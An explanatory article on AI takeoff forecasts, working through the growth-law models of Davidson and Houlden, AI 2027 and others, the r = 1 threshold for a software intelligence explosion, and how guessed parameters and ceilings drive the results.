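# How AI takeoff forecasts depend on guessed parameters, assumed ceilings and missing historical data

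## What a takeoff forecast is made of

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far exceeding them. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast that will happen. The idea behind such forecasts dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so each machine could build a better successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts its mathematical treatment from that argument. Most current forecasts express the argument in a small set of equations, most of which derive from a single growth law that an economist wrote in 1995.

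### The feedback loop

AI improves when developers use more computing power or better software. "Software" means everything except the chips, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, and the tools that developers wrap around a model. People still direct much of the research that improves AI. AI research is fully automated once AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call such a system ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". From then on, better AI does more research, which in turn improves AI. If this loop keeps progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

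Modellers concentrate on software because improvements there feed back into research fastest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume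 that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

AI already does some of the work of developing AI. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. But a workforce a thousand times larger would speed up progress by less than a thousand times, because researchers duplicate each other's work, the easy ideas go first, experiments use up computing power, and a training run can take three months. A forecast is largely a judgement about how these constraints compare with the growth of the workforce.

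### Measuring progress with one number

Forecasters need a single measure of AI progress to put the loop into equations. They usually use effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. Tom Davidson built his 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy around this quantity. In his example, one arithmetic operation used for training with 2025 software might achieve as much as ten with 2020 software.

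Davidson then calculates the length of takeoff as distance divided by speed. The starting point is AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The endpoint is AGI, meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He guesses that the endpoint needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. A fuller simulation of that investment, with more bottlenecks, gave about 12 years. When Davidson let AI speed up the research, the estimate fell to about five years. A Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges, gave a median of about three years.

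Some software improvements let AI do the same work with less computing power, and others let it do things it could not do before. To combine both into one number, "effective compute", a modeller has to convert the second kind into the first, for instance by asking how many extra copies of the old system would be as useful as one smarter system. There is no agreed way to do this conversion. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy by the research group Epoch AI, lists among its limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension and misses improvements whose value depends on the scale of the computation. The meaning of "effective compute" also varies slightly between papers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it only for the research labour that a stock of chips can supply, measured in equivalent human researchers.

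### Speed and arrival date are separate forecasts

An arrival forecast gives the year in which AI reaches some milestone, and a takeoff forecast gives the time between one milestone and a later one. Davidson's 2023 model produced both, with a median arrival year of 2043 for AGI and a takeoff of about three years. An early arrival can go with either a fast or a slow takeoff. If AGI is easy to build, it arrives sooner and the gap between the milestones is smaller, so takeoff is faster. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* also explains that, for a given amount of computing power required for AGI, a faster takeoff goes with a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come before AGI have done less to speed up the research.

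Forecasters adjust the arrival date and the speed of takeoff separately. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland corrected the model's output for what he thought the model left out. He moved the median arrival date from late 2030 to mid-2032. He also raised the chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years, from 43% to 60%.

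Takeoff forecasts also depend on the choice of milestones, so two forecasts of "three years" may describe quite different events. In the same runs of Davidson's model, the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years measured by tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years measured by tasks in software and hardware research, because AI reaches 20% of the research tasks earlier. Davidson also distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact on the world, which regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay for decades.

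### The growth law

How much progress does a given amount of research buy? Charles Jones, an economist, was asking this about whole economies. Earlier theories implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted them. In his version, ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. For AI software the law reads:

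dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S | the level of AI software |
| dS/dt | how fast that level is rising |
| R | research input: the labour and computing power now at work on better software |
| a | a constant that makes the model start at the observed rate of progress |
| λ (lambda) | the duplication parameter: how much of the benefit survives when more researchers work in parallel |
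| β (beta) | the idea-difficulty parameter: how quickly further improvements get harder to find as software gets better |

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, a · R^λ · S^(−β). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a median λ of 0.6 and a median β of 0.25. With those values, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by only about half, since 2^0.6 is roughly 1.5. If research input stays fixed, each doubling of software cuts the growth rate by about 16%. Growth doesn't slow this way in Jones's economies because their growing populations keep supplying new researchers.

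In Davidson and Houlden's version, research input R combines labour L and computing power for experiments C as R = L^α · C^(1−α), leaving out constants. The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour relative to computing power. Their median α is 0.5, which weights the two equally.

After full automation of AI research, software itself supplies the labour. If an improvement lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, L doubles when S doubles. With C fixed, the law becomes:

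dS/dt = constant · S^(λα) · S^(1−β)

Now S appears on both sides, once as the thing that grows and once as the workforce that makes it grow. The growth rate is proportional to S^(λα−β), so everything depends on whether λα is larger or smaller than β. Forecasters usually express the comparison as a ratio, the returns to software research:

r = λ × α / β

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The medians above give 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1.2.

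The ratio r can also be estimated from historical data, because it is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that labour grows steadily, computing power for experiments stays fixed, and software improves at a constant percentage rate. The rate a · R^λ · S^(−β) can stay constant only if the growth of R^λ exactly offsets the decline of S^(−β). Software must therefore double λα/β times for every doubling of labour, and under steady growth cumulative effort doubles along with current labour. This lets an analyst estimate r from the growth rates of software and labour without knowing λ, α or β separately. A forecast also requires the product λα, because r gives the direction in which the pace changes, but how quickly it changes also depends on λα.

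Papers use the letter r for different quantities, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Chan and colleagues leave experimental computing power out of their calculation, so α is 1 and r is λ/β. Ord uses r for the exponent of the whole equation after AI supplies the labour, which in his version is 1 + λ − β. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they generally differ. Davidson and Houlden's medians give a ratio of 1.2 and an exponent of 1.05. Chan and colleagues' averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, give about 1.39 for both, but only because β is close to 1. From here on, r means the ratio.

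### The main models

Six models, or families of models, account for most of the published numbers.

- Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) simulates software research, hardware research and spending together, while AI gradually takes over tasks in research and in the wider economy.
- Epoch AI's *GATE* (March 2025) turns investment into effective compute, effective compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into economic output, part of which goes back into AI.
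- The AI 2027 supplements (April 2025) are the research notes behind a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. The takeoff supplement relies less on r than on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI unaided.
- Davidson and Houlden's model (August 2025) begins at full automation of AI research, fixes the stock of chips, and follows software alone.
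- The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), called the AI Futures Model for short, succeeds the AI 2027 models and puts AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments at the centre of takeoff.
- Tadepalli's model (October 2026) keeps Jones's law but separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work each chip delivers on those tasks.

### Three kinds of assumption

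Parameter values are the most visible assumptions in these models. They include λ, α, β and the initial speed-up, which is how much faster software progress becomes on the day AI takes over the research. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

A model may also need a ceiling, a level of software efficiency at which progress stops. Jones's law has none, so with r above 1 it predicts infinite software efficiency at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Davidson and Houlden place their ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated researchers, and they lower r step by step to zero at that ceiling.

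The assumption readers most easily overlook is the form of the equations, because the table of inputs doesn't list it. Multiplying labour by computing power and raising S to a power are both choices, and Ord shows that other, similarly simple formulas produce different kinds of growth.

Sensitivity is how much an output changes when an assumption changes by a given amount, and it shows which of these choices matter. In Davidson's short calculation, the output changes in direct proportion to the guess. He thought any distance from about one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible, which at half an order of magnitude a year means a takeoff of 2 to 16 years. Doubling Davidson and Houlden's initial speed-up likewise makes the whole episode run twice as fast. An equation's form is harder to vary than a number, because the modeller has to build a second version and compare the results. The returns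 to software research, r, are a number that anyone can vary, but the output does not change in proportion. If r is halved from 1.2 to 0.6, progress slows down from the start instead of accelerating at first.

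## Finding the threshold that decides the outcome

A threshold is the value of an input at which a model's answer to a question changes. To find one, a forecaster picks the question, writes a formula for the answer in terms of the uncertain input, and solves for the threshold. Uncertainty about the input can't change the answer if the threshold lies well outside the input's plausible range, but it leaves the answer unsettled if the threshold lies inside that range. Davidson and Houlden's model for Forethought is small enough to work through by hand.

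### A model in four lines

The simulation starts at full automation of AI research, which Davidson and Houlden define concretely: an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. From there the model moves forward one doubling of software at a time. A doubling is any improvement worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Each step repeats four lines of arithmetic:

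| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| software → 2 × software | moves on by one doubling |
| date → date + doubling time | adds the time that this doubling took |
| doubling time → doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)) | makes the next doubling quicker or slower |
| r → r − (starting r ÷ number of doublings from start to ceiling) | lowers r in equal steps, to zero at the ceiling |

The third line follows from the growth law. After full automation, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(λα−β). The doubling time is ln 2 divided by that rate, so it is proportional to S^(β−λα). Replacing S with 2S therefore multiplies the doubling time by 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden write p for the product λα. Since r = λα/β, β equals p/r, and the exponent β − λα becomes p/r − p:

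next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Progress accelerates when the exponent is negative, which happens when r is above 1. Because p is positive, it affects the exponent's size but not its sign, and the initial doubling time does not appear in the exponent. The threshold for acceleration is therefore exactly r = 1, whatever the other inputs are.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the same threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months for the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months for the 18, so progress slows. If instead each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so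 on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. The threshold is where the papers required double each time, because the workforce doubles too.

### The medians, with no ceiling

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every 3 months and that full automation makes this eight times faster, so the first doubling takes 0.375 months, or about 11 days. Their median p is 0.3. Their median r is 1.2, which they got by adjusting an estimate from computer vision up and down several times. The exponent is then 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.05), or 96.6%, as long as the one before.

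Leaving out the fourth line removes the ceiling and keeps r constant. The doubling times then form a geometric series. If each is shorter than the last, their sum is finite and equals the first doubling time divided by one minus the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. At the median values, the sum is 0.375 / (1 − 0.966), or about 11 months. The table gives the sum for other values of r. These figures and the other no-ceiling figures below are calculated from the published equations, and Davidson and Houlden do not report them.

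| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First 10 doublings | First 50 doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 136.6% | 22 months | about 500,000 years | infinite |
| 0.95 | 101.1% | 3.9 months | 25 months | infinite |
| 1.05 | 99.0% | 3.6 months | 15 months | 38 months |
| 1.2 | 96.6% | 3.2 months | 9.1 months | 11 months |
| 3.6 | 86.1% | 2.1 months | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

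The total in the last column changes much faster below the median r than above it. Tripling r from 1.2 to 3.6 cuts the total by a factor of four. Lowering r by one eighth, from 1.2 to 1.05, more than triples the total, and lowering it by another 0.1 makes the total infinite. An error of 0.1 in r therefore matters far more near 1 than near 3.

If the sum is finite, software in the model reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord suggests treating such a date as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. The equation may still describe most of the rise. If the limit is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, the equation could hold for only a few months and still cover an enormous gain in capability. If the sum is infinite, progress still continues. At r = 0.95, software improves forever, with each doubling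 taking about 1% longer than the last.

The other inputs change the timing but not the outcome. At r = 1.2, doubling p from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the total from 11 months to under 6, and halving it to 0.15 raises the total to about 22. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found the same separation between timing and outcome in a different kind of model. That model compares how strongly better AI raises research productivity with how quickly further progress gets harder, and the threshold is again a ratio of 1. More computing power or more researchers multiply both sides of the comparison, so they speed up progress without moving it across the threshold.

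### Different questions have different thresholds

A thousandfold gain in software, or ten doublings, takes about 3.6 months at r = 1.05 and about 3.9 months at r = 0.95. The two forecasts disagree completely about where progress ends up, but they differ by only about 11 days over this gain, so an observer inside the company could hardly distinguish them. Burtsev similarly concludes that a system that has just crossed the threshold at first looks like one undergoing ordinary acceleration, and that fast progress is not evidence of having crossed it.

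The initial speed-up has far more influence on the first ten doublings. Davidson and Houlden's range for it is 2 to 32. At r = 1.2, those doublings take 13 months at the low end and about 24 days at the high end. Very low values of r do matter early, as the 22 months at r = 0.4 show, but there is no abrupt change at r = 1.

Software progress can be fast at first even when it clearly fizzles out. Eth and Davidson work through a case where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Their example ignores duplication between researchers, which amounts to setting p to 1. With p at 0.3, each doubling would take only 9% longer than the last, instead of 35%.

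Davidson and Houlden's main results are mostly estimates of how much AI progress would fit into a year. They draw each input, including the distance to the ceiling, at random from its full range. They put the chance of more than 3 years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than 10 years at about 20%. The chances of the same amounts of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. For scale, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

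"Years of progress" here means overall progress at recent rates, from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each has supplied half. The simulation holds chips fixed, so 3 years of overall progress require 6 years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings at four doublings a year. Ten years of overall progress require 80 doublings. If software had instead supplied two thirds of recent progress, 3 years of overall progress would require only 18 doublings.

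With these numbers the threshold for "3 years in one" can be calculated as well. At the median p and the median speed-up, and with no ceiling, 24 doublings fit into the first year if r is above about 0.90. A run in which progress slows from the first day can therefore count towards the 60%. This threshold also moves with the speed-up, unlike the threshold for acceleration:

| Initial speed-up | Lowest r that gives 3 years of progress in the first year |
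|---|---|
| 4 | about 1.23 |
| 8 | about 0.90 |
| 16 | about 0.74 |

At a speed-up of 4, the median r of 1.2 is slightly too low to produce 3 years of progress in one year. Someone who cares about that threshold should therefore put at least as much work into estimating the speed-up as into estimating r.

Without a ceiling, making ten years of progress in the first year requires r above about 1.16 at the median speed-up, and the median r is higher than that. Davidson and Houlden nonetheless give this outcome only about a 20% chance, largely because the ceiling they assume starts lowering r from the first doubling. They expect progress this fast only if the ceiling is more than 10 orders of magnitude away and r stays high until software gets close to it.

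In one variant of the simulation, AI's contribution to research grows gradually over five years before full automation, and the starting software is earlier and less advanced. That justifies a higher median r, 1.7 instead of 1.2, and a ceiling three orders of magnitude further off. The chance of 3 years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, while the chance of 10 years of progress in one rises from 17% to 32%. The variant changes several things at once, so the larger rise isn't due to r alone, but it fits the pattern in the table of doublings, where r and the ceiling matter most for long runs.

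Davidson and Houlden also give a probability of about 60% that r starts above 1. This is a separate result from the 60% for 3 years of progress in one, and the two match only by coincidence. They spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, and the share of that range above 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. The figure therefore depends entirely on the endpoints they chose. If they had centred the range on 1 instead of 1.2, still extending it by a factor of three either way, the probability would have been exactly 50%. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives roughly the same chance that the software loop sustains acceleration by itself. The outcome of a single run is extremely sensitive to r near 1, but the probability of that outcome is much less sensitive to small shifts in the range, because the range is so wide.

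### Solving for an input that nobody has measured

A threshold is also useful when an input has no estimate at all. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from a general condition for acceleration. They list every route by which better software speeds up the discovery of further improvements. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along each route and add the results, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's model has a direct route with strength 1 − β and a route through AI labour with strength λα. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λα exceeds β, which is the condition r > 1 again.

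For current AI, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three factors that must exceed 1:

- The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year.
- The second is the effect of more capable AI on research effort, for which they have almost no evidence.
- The third is the effect of software efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks into one score.

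The missing factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. One point is the gap between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, so a research manager could try to estimate whether moving from one to the other raises productivity by that much.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in a survey. From this, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that productivity rose by about 9% a point, compounded. Exceeding the threshold of 15% a point would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same period. The engineers would have to have underestimated their gain by more than a factor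 of two, but Cunningham and colleagues think they very likely overestimated it.

But 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, so for the latest models it could be closer to the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. If the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1, the required gain would double to about 31% a point.

### A threshold applies to a particular loop

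The threshold r = 1 applies only to the feedback loop in which software improves software on fixed chips. Finding r = 0.9 would rule out a software intelligence explosion, but progress as a whole could still accelerate, because AI can also help design better chips and bring in revenue to pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for all these loops together, which is that their combined strength must overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

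In Burtsev's model, improvements can also spread from one laboratory to another through shared tools, publications and recruitment. If enough spread, the whole group can be above the threshold even though every laboratory in it is below. Measuring r inside a single laboratory could then lead to the wrong conclusion about the industry.

Even r above 1 may not be enough. Jones's law allows progress of any speed if enough researchers work at once, which Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds implausible. Today's engineers can't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of them join, because they have to design, build and test improvements in sequence. The duplication parameter λ doesn't capture this limit, because it reduces how much each extra researcher contributes but never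 to zero.

Trammell's alternative adds a cap on how much research can usefully happen at once. The cap rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result stands. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. An explosion requires passing the usual threshold in all three cases, but passing it is enough only in the first two. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the cap rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording the team size at which additional agents mostly duplicate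 each other's work.

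## Sorting measured inputs from guesses

Davidson and Houlden's medians for r and the initial speed-up, 1.2 and 8, don't come straight from data. To judge such a number, a reader has to trace it to its sources, write down every conversion, and classify each number involved as measured (someone observed it), elicited (experts estimated it) or chosen (the modeller picked it). A calculated number is no more reliable than the least reliable input that has much effect on it. Noting which sources recur also helps, because two estimates that depend on the same survey aren't independent evidence.

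### How r went from 1.4 to 1.2

The chain of estimates starts with Epoch AI's study of computer vision. Each time the number of researchers doubled, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times, so developers needed less computing power to train a system to the same standard. Davidson and Houlden consider this the best data available and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Grade |
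|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | none | 1.4 | measured |
| Software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 | chosen from between two measured values |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 | chosen |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | chosen |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to work with | × 9/16 | 1.7 | measured, but the comparison is rough |
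| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | calculated from a chosen ceiling |

The model counts any improvement worth twice as many copies of the AI as a doubling of software, so it needs the capability adjustment to account for smarter models. With better training efficiency, a company can train a smarter model on the same chips, which may be worth more than extra copies. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that one doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give more weight to the experiments and settle on 2. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 would give a final r of 1.0 and 2.5 would give 1.5, so whether progress clearly accelerates depends on which evidence is used for this step.

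Both pieces of evidence also come from ordinary levels of ability. One commenter on the paper objected that there is almost no data on researchers far above the human range, whose work in a month might be beyond any number of humans. Davidson replied that he takes the value of a small gain in ability and assumes that every further gain of that size has the same effect. He also said the model makes two unrealistic assumptions here, which he hopes roughly cancel out. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the takeoff supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) argue that a factor of 2 is too small, because new algorithms can reach abilities that old ones would never reach with any amount of computing power. They concede that gains of this kind are harder to measure. Their forecast implies an r of about 4.

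Davidson and Houlden say that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can make AI think faster, but that their benefits may run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. The increase of 45% is a judgement rather than a calculated figure.

The growth law provides a check on the next step, the cut for computing power. Davidson and Houlden elsewhere give labour and computing power equal weight. With those weights, if computing power for experiments had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, it would account for half of the measured doublings. The right factor would then be 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the final r would be 0.8. They defend 0.75 by arguing that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips, so companies can't do more of these experiments than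 before. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two thirds, which divides the returns by three and puts them below 1. Using a factor of one third at this step would give a final r of about 0.5.

The hardware adjustment compares two measurements. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 9 months. OpenAI held the level of performance fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to researchers getting larger and larger machines, on which there are still easy improvements to find. They note that a fixed level of performance isn't quite the same as fixed hardware, since reaching it takes less hardware every year.

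The last step assumes that r falls evenly to zero as software approaches a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, so each order of magnitude lowers r by 0.17. Epoch AI measured software improving by about one order of magnitude every two years. Davidson and Houlden allow for three orders by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5. The ceiling, however, is mostly guesswork. In the variant of their simulation that starts from earlier software, the median ceiling is 14 orders of magnitude away, which would give a final r of 1.3 here.

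Davidson and Houlden also try to avoid the capability conversion by counting only improvements in how efficiently AI runs. They lower 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency usually brings a smaller gain in running efficiency. Then they raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other efficiency gains, and conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this version leaves out the main chain's three final downward adjustments. Applying just two of them, 0.75 and 9/16, would lower the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. The case for r above 1 therefore depends on the capability conversion much more than this cross-check suggests.

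### How the errors compound

Suppose that each of the five adjustments could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, and that the errors are independent. Some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√5 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.91, and e^0.91 ≈ 2.5

An r of 1.2 could then easily be as low as 0.5 or as high as 3. If all five errors went the same way, the combined factor would be 7.6 instead of 2.5. Giving the starting estimate the same uncertainty raises the 2.5 to 2.7.

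Davidson and Houlden let r vary by a factor of three in each direction, which is close to the range that modest errors at each step would produce. That range may still be too narrow, because if a factor of 1.5 is the typical error at each step rather than the largest possible one, more than a fifth of the results would fall outside their limits of 0.4 and 3.6. To keep r above 1, the combined error would have to stay below a factor of 1.2, which would require each adjustment to be accurate to within about 8%.

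In practice the errors aren't independent. The simulation assumes that software has recently doubled every 3 months. Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 8 or 9 months for training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months to account for improvements after the main training run, and then to 3 because better training also makes AI more capable. This last step uses the same capability conversion that doubled r, so a mistake in the conversion would affect both inputs.

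### Where the initial speed-up comes from

Davidson and Houlden based their range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up on these estimates:

| Method | Speed-up | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Ask researchers for the overall effect | 10 | five researchers |
| Ask them about each cause of faster progress | 28 | the same five researchers |
| Ask how much less computing power would slow people down | 21 | small polls, adjusted by Kokotajlo and Lifland |
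| Multiply a list of specific gains | 5 or 417 | guesses by Kokotajlo and Lifland, for two different systems |
| Apply the growth law | 15 | Davidson and Houlden's own medians for λ and α |

They also suggest imagining an AI company with far fewer and slower researchers, but this thought experiment gives no number.

In the survey, five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Asked directly, they expected overall AI progress to be about five times faster on average. Davidson and Houlden double this to about ten for software progress alone, since software accounts for half of overall progress. The employees also separately estimated the speedups from things like fewer bugs and smaller experiments, and these estimates multiplied to 14, or 28 after doubling. Their answers about the same scenario therefore differed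 by almost a factor of three, depending on the wording.

The 21 comes from a longer chain of estimates. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought researchers at leading companies depend more on computing power, but their summary table attributes the 40% to the survey. They then estimated a speed of 22% with a thirtieth of the computing power. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought, so progress speeds up by a factor of 30 × 0.22, or about 7. Multiplying by 3, a guess at the effect of having 30 times as many workers, gives 21. Starting from the survey's 60%, the same steps give about 42.

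The figures of 5 and 417 describe different systems. The 5 is for a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers but leaves people to choose most of the experiments, while the 417 is for a "superhuman AI researcher", which does everything the best human researcher does. Davidson and Houlden's fully automated researchers are closer to the coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 417 by multiplying the coder's 5 by seven more guessed factors, such as 2 to 8 for choosing better experiments by thinking more. They wrote that the result "feels too high" and used 25 instead. But the 5 is also a product of five guessed factors, rounded down from 5.8, and they acknowledge that the implausible 417 is a reason to lower it. The survey of five researchers gives another reason, since their guesses about separate causes multiplied to much more than their overall guess.

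The growth law gives a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for researchers who think 30 times as fast, and 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8, for 30 times as many researchers, which multiply to 15. The 0.5 in both exponents is α, the weight of labour relative to computing power. The product would be 5 if α were 0.3 and 45 if it were 0.7. The 0.6 represents how much parallel labour helps, and Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence on that. Since the simulation uses the same medians, this calculation only shows that the speed-up is consistent with their other assumptions.

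The four estimates other than 5 and 417 have a geometric mean of about 17. Davidson and Houlden roughly halve it, arguing that weaker AI will already have found many of the easy improvements by the time research is fully automated. That is a good reason to go lower, but it doesn't determine how much lower. The halving has a large effect on the forecast. Without a ceiling, lowering the speed-up from 16 to 8 raises the r needed for three years of progress in the first year from about 0.74 to about 0.90.

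### How AI 2027 calculates takeoff

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into gaps between milestones and ask two questions about each gap. How long would human researchers take to cross it without help from AI and without more computing power? And how much would AI speed them up? Their median answers are:

| From | To | Human-only time | Speed-up at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
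| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 and 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 and 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 and 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The human-only times add up to well over a century, as *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* points out, and the speed-ups compress them into less than a year. The simulation raises the speed-up exponentially across each gap. If D is the human-only time and the speed-up rises from m₁ to m₂, then:

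calendar time = D × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the middle gap, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.3 years. The arithmetic is simple, so the forecast depends almost entirely on where D and the speed-ups come from.

The 4-year figure summarises four cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher. They give a 25% chance that AI will need only new training tasks, which would take people about 2 years. They give a 30% chance that the training will also require much more computing power, and a 30% chance that progress will depend on an unsolved scientific problem. They guess about 5 years for each of the last two cases.

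The 19 years come from a formula, but its inputs are guesses too. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that people will have accumulated 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matches a median researcher at the leading company. They guess that matching the best researcher would take 5 more years, which multiplies the accumulated research by 1.5. They define the superintelligent researcher as being twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. The accumulated research must then grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19. If they had guessed 10 years instead of 5, the formula would give 60 years instead of 19. Their 80% range for that guess, 1 to 25 years, gives a range of 2.3 to 380 years for the middle gap. For the last gap, the range is 2.4 to a million years, and they think the upper end is probably too high.

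Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a speed-up of 25 because two methods gave 26 and 24, and the agreement surprised them. But both methods multiply by the same 2.5, so an error in that number would change both results by the same factor and they would still agree. One method starts from the 21 described above, and the other from the survey of five researchers. Both then multiply by 2.5 because every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher. The 2.5 is based on a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by its best people would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by median people. Kokotajlo and Lifland count half of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, because real companies already employ some of the best. The rise from 25 to 250 is based on the same eight people's estimate that better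 research taste alone has an effect of 3.25, since two such steps give a factor of about ten.

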